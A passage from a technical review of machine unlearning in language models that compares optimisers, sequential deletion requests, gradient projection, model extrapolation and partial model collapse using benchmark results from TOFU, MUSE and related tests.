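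They also tested models on the straight line between Adam's solution and each of the others. Performance stayed steady along the lines to the signSGD and 1-bit Adam models but not along the line to the zeroth-order model, which suggests that zeroth-order training reached a separate region. Cheng and Amiri found that second-order optimisation also leads to a different region. Even along trained, curved paths, the largest barrier in forgetting scores averaged 8.1 between first- and second-order solutions, compared with 3.0 between models that differed only in their random seed. But a separate region is not necessarily flatter, as the second-order optimiser Sophia did worst in the quantisation test.

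An unlearned model's distance from its original weights is, on its own, a poor explanation for its resistance to relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned models on TOFU and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between this distance and the amount of knowledge recovered. In one set of 1-billion-parameter models, NPO and RMU had moved almost equally far (0.75 and 0.77), but relearning raised a measure of extractable text by 0.21 for NPO and 0.64 for RMU.

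A better predictor was whether the changes fell on weights that mattered more for the forget set than for the retain set, with a correlation of −0.78. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation entering it, so fine-tuning on the retain set hardly changes a weight whose input is active only on the forget set. This predictor separates pruning, which changes selected weights, from ordinary fine-tuning much better than it ranks fine-tuning methods against each other, so it may be of little use in judging the choice of optimiser.

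The size of each weight change relative to Δ clearly matters for quantisation. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that changes concentrated in selected layers survived 4-bit rounding more often than changes spread across the whole model. Researchers could separate the effects of distance and flatness by running Adam and a zeroth-order method until both had moved the weights equally far and produced equal forgetting, then comparing recovery.

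### Newer optimisers, momentum and clipping

*Spectral Unlearning* offers evidence against the idea that less information is better. It tests Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP, which treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately. If a matrix's gradient has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, the ideal update is

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon gives every direction in the gradient the same step size. For example, a gradient with singular values of 10 and 0.1 becomes an update whose singular values are both 1. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls Muon a matrix counterpart of signSGD. Muon discards the sizes of the singular values but keeps information about how the weights relate to each other, so it is unclear where it belongs in the ranking by grade.

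With gradient difference on TOFU's 10% split, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 with SOAP, 0.50 with Muon and 0.38 with AdamW. With NPO, it scored 0.72 or 0.73 with all three, so the optimiser mattered much less when the forget loss had a lower bound. SOAP and Muon also worked over a wider range of learning rates than AdamW for gradient difference. After relearning on a tenth of the forget set, models unlearned with SOAP reproduced less of the forgotten text than those unlearned with AdamW, for all three forget losses tested. SOAP uses more information about the gradient than Adam does, so using a simpler optimiser can't be the only way to make forgetting durable.

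Momentum, the running average of past gradients, can weaken updates when training alternates between forgetting and retention. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between +1 for forgetting and −1 for retention, and each new gradient contributes 10% of the average. The average settles at about ±0.05, so each step keeps only about a twentieth of its own gradient. Keeping a separate average for each objective avoids this cancellation, but Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DualOptim+* that doing so brings only marginal gains in language models, where the forget and retain gradients don't always conflict. Their method combines a shared average with a separate correction for each objective. Momentum can save computation when it builds up in a consistent direction, and Chen and colleagues found that HAMU needed fewer steps with AdamW.

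Sophia caps each weight's update separately. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead scales the whole forget gradient to about 10% of the retain gradient's length. The paper proves that the retain loss then falls if the learning rate is small enough, since the forget gradient can cancel at most a tenth of the progress on retention. The rule does not guarantee forgetting, because if the angle between the two gradients exceeds about 96 degrees, the combined step makes the model fit the forget set better. Warm-up can prevent early loss spikes in pre-training, but it seems not to have been tested comparably in unlearning.

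## What happens when deletion requests keep arriving?

Nearly all the experiments so far remove one forget set from a freshly trained model. A developer who answers requests as they arrive has to start each run from the weights produced by the previous one, and settings that look safe on the first request can fail by the third.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tests four deletion requests in sequence, each for a different set of BBC articles from the MUSE benchmark. It uses SimNPO with and without the extra term that separates forgotten from retained text. The table shows the retained-knowledge score after each request.

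| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| With the extra term, weight 1 | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| With the extra term, weight 0.3 | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

After one request, a developer would have preferred the weight of 0.3 to 1. The higher weight also has a drawback, because its forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the four requests, while plain SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.

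Gradient ascent fails sooner. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used it on Llama-3-8B for 100 requests in a row. A single run had little effect, but accuracy on both the forget and retain sets fell rapidly within 25 requests. This is unsurprising, because ascent has no stopping point and a series of short runs therefore amounts to one long run.

### Why later requests do more damage

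Repeated deletion requests damage a model partly because the losses accumulate. If every request removed 1% of the model's remaining utility, 300 requests would leave only 5% of the original. But the loss per request can also grow, as Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. They removed five groups of four TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, one group per request, using NPO with a retain loss. Model utility fell from 0.524 to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and finally 0.184. The last request reduced utility three times as much as the first, even though the team halved the learning rate after every request.

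They then removed each group separately from the original model, tuning the learning rate so that the overlap with the forgotten answers matched the sequential run. Utility still fell more in the sequential run, and the difference grew with each request. The model had also partly forgotten the later authors before it was trained to forget them. Wuerkaixi and colleagues argue that unlearning half-forgotten data at full strength goes too far, which they call cascading degradation. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) had already reported a benefit of the same effect, since later batches of text needed only one or two passes to forget.

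The team proves a version of this for gradient ascent on a logistic model. The two forget sets have n examples each, with matching labels. Each example in the first set must overlap with its partner in the second, and much more strongly than with any other example. Both runs take T steps at the same learning rate. If the rows of X are the second set's inputs, and Δ is the change in the weights while unlearning that set, then

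‖XΔ_after‖ > ‖XΔ_alone‖ + TC√n

Here "after" means the model has already unlearned the first set, "alone" means it has not, and C is a positive constant. The quantity ‖XΔ‖ measures how far the second set's logits move.

The second unlearning run starts with larger steps because the ascent step contains the factor 1 − p, and unlearning the first set lowers p on the second. In the earlier two-answer example, if two requests act on the same logit difference z, the first 60 steps lower z by 4.4 and the next 60 lower it by 59.

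The direction of the result is right, but the extra change can't keep growing with T, because both runs eventually take steps of the same maximum size. In the example, the two changes are 943 and 1,000 with 1,000 steps per request, a difference of 57, compared with 55 after 60 steps.

The proof also assumes an equal number of steps, whereas a developer could stop the second run early. The proof therefore doesn't directly explain why sequential unlearning reduced utility more when forgetting was matched. One possible explanation is that text overlap is a poor way to match forgetting. Once a model gives a wrong answer, the overlap may hardly change even as the right answer becomes much less likely, so the sequential model could still have forgotten far more.

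The similarity between requests seems to matter in practice too. When requests alternated between news articles and Harry Potter books, the first switch to a different kind of text did less damage than removing two of the books in a row.

### Confining each request to different weights

Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed ALKN to limit both the accumulation and the over-forgetting. It builds on task vectors, which reverse the effect of learning the forget set instead of using gradient ascent. For each request, ALKN does the following:

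1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts 0.8 times the resulting weight change from the current model.
2. During this fine-tuning, it multiplies each token's loss by 1/(1 + e^(10(1 − p))), where p is the token's probability before the request. The factor is 0.5 for p = 1 but only 0.007 for p = 0.5, so half-forgotten tokens count for little.
3. It gradually narrows training from all the weights to 30% of them, favouring weights that earlier requests did not use.
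4. It applies a lower learning rate to weights that earlier requests changed substantially.

The table shows results on Phi-1.5 after the fifth request. The team counts an overlap of about 0.35 with the forgotten answers as sufficient forgetting.

| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.32 | 0.18 |
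| NPO with a second-order optimiser | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| ALKN without the token factors | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| ALKN without the narrowing | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| ALKN without the lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.38 |

All three parts helped. The version without token factors forgot more than it needed to, as expected from the account of cascading degradation. The paper reports that ALKN lost less than 0.06 in utility, measured from the end of the first request. Measured from the original model, the loss is 0.07. ALKN did less well on three Harry Potter books, where its score for completing general text fell from 0.76 to 0.56, although the score for NPO with a retain loss fell to zero.

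The rule for choosing weights appears to contain a sign error. It favours weights whose forget-set and retain-set gradients have the same sign. Subtracting the task vector from those weights raises both losses, so the rule as printed selects changes that harm retention. Either the code differs from the paper, or limiting the update to the chosen weights helps for another reason, such as making successive requests change different weights.

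### Hundreds of requests

Most tests of repeated unlearning use ten requests or fewer. Xu and colleagues tested up to 300 requests, each to remove one synthetic text from a collection of 600 that included personal profiles, research papers, code and misinformation. Their method, FIT, has three steps.

The first is a filter for repeated content. FIT splits each request into chunks and compares them with earlier requests. It drops a chunk only if the chunk closely resembles something already unlearned and leaving it out barely changes the loss. The developer therefore has to keep numerical representations of deleted texts, which is awkward if the requests concern privacy.

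FIT then measures how steeply the loss changes with the input's embedding, the vector that represents the text inside the model. It trains on random labels when this value is low, uses NPO when it is medium, and adds a penalty to NPO for changing predictions on retained data when it is high. Finally, it switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, and updates only the quarter of layers with the largest effect (8 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B).

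The evaluation combines answer probability, text overlap and token accuracy into a geometric mean F, and compares it with the same mean F_ref for a reference model trained only on the retain set:

score = max(0, 1 − |F/F_ref − 1|)

A model scores 0.5 whether its value is half or 1.5 times the reference value. Each cell below gives the score on the forget set, then on the retain set.

| Method on Llama-3-8B | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | MMLU after 300 (%) |
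|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with a prediction penalty | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 62.2 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 |

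FIT's performance declined most between 60 and 120 requests and then levelled off, and its final MMLU accuracy was close to the reference model's 66.0%. On the larger Qwen3-14B, FIT's MMLU accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the reference model's, but its accuracy on a mathematics test was 74.3%, compared with the reference model's 84.8%. FIT used about half as much memory as gradient ascent and less than a third as much as ALKN.

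Damage didn't always accumulate steadily. Gradient difference had almost destroyed retained knowledge after 60 requests, but the model later recovered much of it, presumably because each new request involved more training on retained data. With the same method, the retain score of a chat version of the model went from 0.03 to 0.15, 0.43, 0.06 and 0.21. The intermediate scores are approximate because Xu and colleagues interpolated the reference models instead of training one for each stage.

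In the ablation, using one fixed algorithm instead of choosing between several lowered the final retain score from 0.71 to 0.07. This drop probably overstates the value of switching algorithms, since in the table, using NPO with a prediction penalty throughout reached 0.60 without FIT's other steps.

### Unlearning all the requests together

Wuerkaixi and colleagues also compared unlearning requests one after another with unlearning all the requests received so far in a single run, again with matched text overlap. Utility fell steeply with sequential unlearning, but only mildly with single runs as the combined forget set grew.

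Joint unlearning can still damage the model. In the *MUSE* experiments, utility under gradient ascent and NPO fell both as a single forget set grew and over four successive requests. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) recommends splitting a forget set into chunks, arguing that unlearning everything at once is unstable. The comparison by Wuerkaixi and colleagues is better evidence on this point because they tried to hold forgetting constant.

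The main drawback of joint unlearning is that the developer must keep the original model and all the data people have asked it to delete. Restarting for every request also takes much more computation. If the work is proportional to the size of the forget set, five equal requests take 15 units of work instead of 5, and 300 take 45,150 instead of 300. The developer can avoid this by waiting to combine requests, but may then miss a legal deadline. *ICCU* (2026) proposes a compromise of collecting requests and processing them in periodic rounds.

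### Which single-run remedies have researchers tested in sequence?

Bounded losses slow the decline in model performance but don't stop it. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested ten successive deletion requests on Llama 3.1. Gradient ascent lowered MMLU accuracy from 58% to 31% by the fifth request. Gradient difference preserved MMLU accuracy, but the model's conversation score fell from 8.0 to 4.9 between the fourth and fifth requests. With NPO, which uses a bounded loss, performance declined gradually.

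Second-order optimisers have not stopped language models from degrading as deletion requests accumulate. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), preference-based unlearning had lowered scores by 20% on one unrelated test and 30% on another by the fourth request, with or without a second-order optimiser. Simpler models behave much better. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that one to three Newton steps per deletion are enough to keep the model close to a retrained one, even when a fixed share of the data is deleted one example at a time.

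The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, and access to all the retained data at every step. Under these conditions, each update corrects most of the error left by earlier updates. If every request adds an error of 1 and each update first halves the existing error, the total never exceeds 2. Without that correction, it reaches 300 after 300 requests. A language model's loss has no single minimum to guide updates back from earlier errors, and gradient ascent can enlarge those errors.

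Gradient projection has had some success. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, protect earlier forgetting by changing each layer's gradient G to

G(I − VVᵀ)

The columns of V are the main directions of that layer's input activations on earlier forget sets. With projection, the new update has almost no effect on the layer's response to those inputs, so it neither restores the old knowledge nor suppresses it further. After five TOFU requests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO's utility was 0.571 with projection and 0.456 without it, compared with 0.667 before unlearning. Some of this gain came from weaker forgetting, since overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.33 with projection and 0.21 without. Each request may also reserve up to 256 directions per layer, so eight requests could leave none for later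 updates in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

In the same experiments, ALKN's utility on a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.534 after one request to 0.004 after five, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it still worked after 300. The studies used different models and data, and Belieni and colleagues used only one seed, so it is unclear how well ALKN works outside its original tests.

Avoiding gradient ascent isn't enough to keep unlearning stable. Belieni and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about forgotten authors, and utility fell from 0.599 to 0.037 over five requests. A more elaborate refusal method in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) remained stable over four topics on a 3-billion-parameter model. The share of forgotten facts that at least one question could still draw out fell from 95% to 3%, while accuracy on retained questions fell only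 from 53.2% to 51.6%. The method also rescales the forget loss to balance the two gradients, much as NGDiff does.

These papers do not test SAM, PCGrad, bounded adapters or zeroth-order optimisers. SAM would be especially worth testing, because the margin it leaves against relearning could be a disadvantage here. If SAM lowers the probability of forgotten answers further, it may also lower the probability of related answers that a later request will target, making over-forgetting worse.

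## Can a model forget without gradient ascent?

ALKN unlearns without gradient ascent by training on the forget data and then subtracting the resulting weight change. Some researchers think unlearning in general should work this way, using ordinary gradient descent instead of ascent.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, argue that NPO and similar remedies only change how strongly ascent acts, so the instability remains. On TOFU, they combined the retain loss with either ascent or descent on the forget set, at several loss weights. At every weight, ascent damaged answers about the real world more than descent did and moved the model further from the original. But the descent runs taught the model the forget set, so the comparison shows only that ascent is more disruptive than ordinary training.

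They also propose a rule, stated as a definition and not proved, that fine-tuning should never reverse the gradients of earlier training. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* provides evidence against this rule, since it shows that a single ascent step of the right size can unlearn successfully. The case for abandoning ascent therefore depends on how well the alternatives work.

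### Memorise, then reverse

Model extrapolation, the method Huang and colleagues propose, starts by making the model worse at forgetting. Ordinary descent trains the original weights w₀ to memorise the forget set, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. This gives new weights w_mem. The method then moves the original weights the opposite way:

w_new = w₀ − α(w_mem − w₀)

The step length α is positive. If memorising raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 and α is 2, the weight ends at 0.48.

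In the earlier two-answer example, the logit difference z starts at 4, and each memorising step raises it by 1 − p. The steps shrink as p rises, so 80 of them raise z only to 4.90. The table shows the model's state after the reversal.

| Step length α | z | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 8 | −3.19 | 0.04 |

Eighty steps of gradient ascent from the same start lower p to 0.000000004. Another 80 steps would lower z by a further 80, while another 80 memorising steps raise it by less than 0.5, so the exact stopping point matters little for the memorising run.

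Extrapolation and gradient ascent are more alike than this contrast suggests. After a single step of plain gradient descent, reversing the change is exactly one step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of αη. Over longer runs, Huang and colleagues found that memorising moved the weights in almost the opposite direction to NPO. Extrapolation therefore seems to move the weights in roughly the same direction as ascent, but the developer sets how far they move.

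The convergence proofs do not address that distance. Huang and colleagues prove that the memorising run reaches its minimum without collapsing, under assumptions that include the gradient being zero only at the lowest possible loss. For logistic regression, Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that the memorising loss falls at every step if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest possible curvature. Both proofs cover only the memorising run, not the model after the reversal.

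### Does the step length become the new stopping problem?

Near a minimum of the retain loss, the increase in that loss grows with the square of the distance the weights move. If memorising raises the retain loss by 0.001, reversing it with α = 4 raises that loss by about 0.016, and α = 8 by about 0.064. These increases are much smaller than those in a runaway gradient ascent run, but the loss also has no upper limit here.

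Huang and colleagues tested five step lengths on Llama-2-7B. The first two columns of results are from TOFU, and the rest are from MUSE's news articles.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Word-for-word recall | Forget-set knowledge | Retained knowledge | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 | 0.635 | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 1.000 | 0.627 | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
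| Gradient ascent | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| NPO | 0.007 | 0.632 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Extrapolation, α = 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.631 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 | −93.1 |
| Extrapolation, α = 1 | 0.018 | 0.636 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| Extrapolation, α = 2 | 0.026 | 0.641 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 0.063 | 0.650 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| Extrapolation, α = 8 | 0.032 | 0.642 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

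Forget quality passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only at α = 4, and only narrowly. It rises and falls with the step length, much as it does with the number of ascent steps. On the news articles, the step length that gives the closest match to the retrained model is about 2 for recall, below 1 for knowledge and between 4 and 8 for privacy.

So the problem of when to stop does become one of choosing the step length, but in a milder form. The longest step tested removed about a tenth of the retained knowledge, whereas gradient ascent destroyed all of it. Trying another step length also takes little compute, because the same memorising run can be reused for every length. Calculating five versions of the model took 4.7 seconds. The method needs three copies of the weights, compared with two for NPO, though the subtraction can run on the computer's main processor. Developers still have no way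 to recognise the right step length, α, without a retrained model.

The comparison with gradient ascent is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Huang and colleagues define gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term, whereas extrapolation has its penalty. NPO with a retain loss is a fairer comparison, and it kept 37.5 points of retained knowledge when Reisizadeh and colleagues ran it on the same articles, still far below extrapolation's 54.9. The TOFU figures in the table show no collapse under gradient ascent, but Huang and colleagues also followed training on TOFU's 5% split. There, utility dropped suddenly under both gradient ascent and gradient difference, and forget quality then collapsed, while extrapolation kept utility satisfactory.

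Plain task vectors, which use the same subtraction without the penalty, left word-for-word recall at 57.2. With the penalty, even α = 0.5 cut it to 36.5. This is hard to explain, because a penalty for changing retained predictions should, if anything, limit forgetting. The two runs probably differed in some other way.

A variant that teaches the model to say it doesn't know the answer also brings back gradient ascent. During memorisation, it raises the loss on that refusal so that the later reversal will lower it.

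### What else does the subtraction remove?

*Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task's weight change hardly affects another task if the two changes are nearly perpendicular. The paper presents this as an advantage over gradient ascent, but the protection comes mostly from assuming that the changes are nearly perpendicular. In the logistic model of ascent, a retained input perpendicular to the forget set was equally safe.

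The task vectors for related texts are not perpendicular, so removing one text can also affect the others. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model with a step length of 1. The overlap between the model's output and the target text fell from 0.257 to 0.114. It also fell from 0.269 to 0.156 for closely related text, and from 0.194 to 0.154 for less related text. The fall for closely related text is a success only if the developer wanted to remove that text too.

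The damage also builds up over successive requests. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues used plain task vectors to unlearn five groups of TOFU authors one after another, Phi-1.5's utility fell from 0.52 to 0.30. NPO ended at 0.18 with a retain loss and at 0.28 with a penalty for changing retained predictions, so the penalty preserved nearly as much utility as dropping ascent did.

### Training the model on its own answers

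Partial model collapse needs no reversal. Model collapse is the loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on its own output, and it normally counts as a fault. (It is different from the catastrophic collapse that gradient ascent causes.) Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, induce it on purpose, for the sensitive questions only. Each training step works as follows:

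1. Draw several answers to each forget question from the current model.
2. Score each answer by how little it overlaps with the answer the model gave before unlearning.
3. Fine-tune on the highest-scoring answer with the ordinary prediction loss, and add the ordinary loss on retained questions, weighted by λ.

The method uses only gradient descent to minimise both losses, neither of which can fall below zero. The original answer becomes less likely because training makes other answers more likely.

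A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the original answer has probability q and all other answers share the same, higher score. If the model draws n answers, the original is chosen only if every draw produces it, which has probability qⁿ. If the model then fits the chosen answers exactly, the original's probability falls from q to qⁿ in one round. With n = 5, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.59, then 0.07, then 0.000002. Starting from 0.999, it falls to 0.995, 0.975, 0.88, 0.54 and then 0.04. The slow start and sudden fall resemble gradient ascent, but here training can settle once the answer has changed.

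If q is exactly 1, the model never changes, so Scholten and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model initially gives some probability to a top-scoring answer. The expected score then converges to its maximum and its variance to zero. Sampling and fitting errors drive ordinary model collapse, but the theorem assumes there are none, so the convergence comes from choosing the best answer each time. The theorem also lets the model change its answer to one question without affecting any other, so it can't show that the collapse would be limited to the questions the model is meant to forget.

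Scholten and colleagues present the method as better for privacy because the loss never contains the true answers. This is only partly true, because the scoring uses the model's original answers, which overlapped with the true ones by 0.92 to 0.99 after training on TOFU.

### The comparison over 500 runs

Scholten and colleagues tested 100 configurations each of partial model collapse and six other methods (gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO, SimNPO and training on "I don't know") on TOFU's 10% split. They ran every configuration with five seeds on Phi-1.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each configuration once on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, leaving out NPO and DPO because of the compute required. Partial model collapse gave the best trade-offs between forgetting and utility on all three models.

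This search is much larger than most in the field, but it was uneven even though each method had the same number of configurations. NPO always ran for 10 passes with a retain weight of at most 1.5, while partial model collapse ran for up to 20 passes. Zhang and colleagues had already found that NPO did better on the same split with a retain weight of 2.

The forgetting score also keeps rising as overlap with the true answers falls, so an empty reply gets full marks. Before they were trained on any of the invented authors, Phi-1.5 scored only 58% and the Llama model 75%, so a score near 100% does not indicate that a model resembles a retrained one. The unlearned models answered with inventions, gibberish or refusals, and the Llama model typically gave no answer at all. Scholten and colleagues say they aim to remove information from the output, a narrower goal than matching a retrained model.

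Training was also not always steady. Utility dropped considerably when the answers collapsed, then quickly recovered, so a run stopped at that point would look like a failure. With ten samples per question, Phi-1.5 reached this point only in the eighth pass. Gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that shouldn't alter the results, produced entirely different training curves from the same seed and settings. Training without ascent is evidently still sensitive to small differences between runs.

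### Does the collapse stay on the intended questions?

On TOFU, a model can mostly forget without gradient ascent by using partial model collapse. Scholten and colleagues measured how unlearning changed the probability of forget-set words in ordinary Wikipedia text. NPO lowered the probability by 0.12 on average, and for some words it fell from near 1 to near 0. With partial model collapse, the changes averaged about zero. NPO also made some correct answers so unlikely that an attacker could often find them by choosing the least likely option in a multiple-choice question. Partial model collapse did not expose answers in this way.

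General ability declined a little. The Llama model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 60.4% to 59.2% and Gemma's from 71.5% to 69.3%. The largest drop was Phi-1.5's, from 76.2% to 68.9% on an easy science test. The starting scores are from before the models were trained on TOFU, so unlearning may not have caused all of the loss.

An independent test in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) went badly. The aim was to stop coding models from recommending software packages that don't exist. Each cell gives the share of recommended packages that were invented, then the average coding-test score.

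| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 16-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% / 67.0 | 27.8% / 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% / 67.0 | 13.8% / 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% / 66.1 | 17.6% / 76.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8% / 51.7 | 16.7% / 67.8 |

Gradient ascent beat partial model collapse on both counts and did almost no harm to coding. The task suits ascent unusually well because ascent can act on the invented names without touching the words around them. Partial model collapse is a poor fit because ordinary coding requests produce the invented packages, so the method has no separate set of sensitive questions to target. It was also a baseline for a competing method, and the paper doesn't describe how carefully the team tuned it.

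That competing method raises the probability of real packages with ordinary gradient descent and lowers that of invented ones with NPO. On the smaller model, 12.1% of packages were still invented after descent alone, 12.4% after NPO alone, and 2.6% after both together. On the larger model, descent alone achieved little, with 24.1% still invented, while NPO alone reached 7.1%. In this task, at least, descent could not replace NPO.

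Spracklen and colleagues also found that drawing new samples on every pass made training unstable, which they attribute to the training target constantly changing. Reusing each set of samples for 14 passes lowered the share of invented packages from 13.8% to 4.0%. They don't report whether the total amount of training stayed the same.

### Cost and relearning

Partial model collapse is slower than most alternatives because it samples several answers per question. On one H200 processor, 20 passes took up to 40 minutes for Phi-1.5 and about 20 minutes for the Llama model, which sped up once its answers became empty. Ten passes took about 200 minutes for Gemma. *SAUL* reports less than five minutes on the same TOFU split with another 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though the hardware and number of passes may have differed. Extrapolation takes about as much compute as NPO.

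There is little evidence on relearning. Huang and colleagues tested relearning of WMDP material with Llama-2-7B. They used a score on which lower values mean the model has forgotten more, and the original model scored 5.21.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.53 | 4.88 |
| NPO | 0.98 | 5.01 |
| Extrapolation | 0.54 | 3.82 |

Extrapolation's score rose by 3.28, almost as much as gradient ascent's 3.35, although they call extrapolation much more resistant. It ended lower mainly because it started lower, and a larger margin may again be the reason. They report no measure of general ability for these models, which matters because *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models recovered little in a similar test if their general behaviour had already collapsed. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Scholten and colleagues compare their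 method with SAM or gradient projection, so neither method has been tested directly against the better forms of stabilised ascent.

Scholten and colleagues leave relearning to future work. A model that has learned to say nothing might start answering again after training on a few examples. Their attack on the Llama model offers some reassurance, though it did not change the weights as relearning would. The attack forced each reply to begin with "The answer is:" and drew 100 samples per question. The version trained to say "I don't know" then revealed much of what it had supposedly forgotten, while the version trained by partial model collapse revealed very little.
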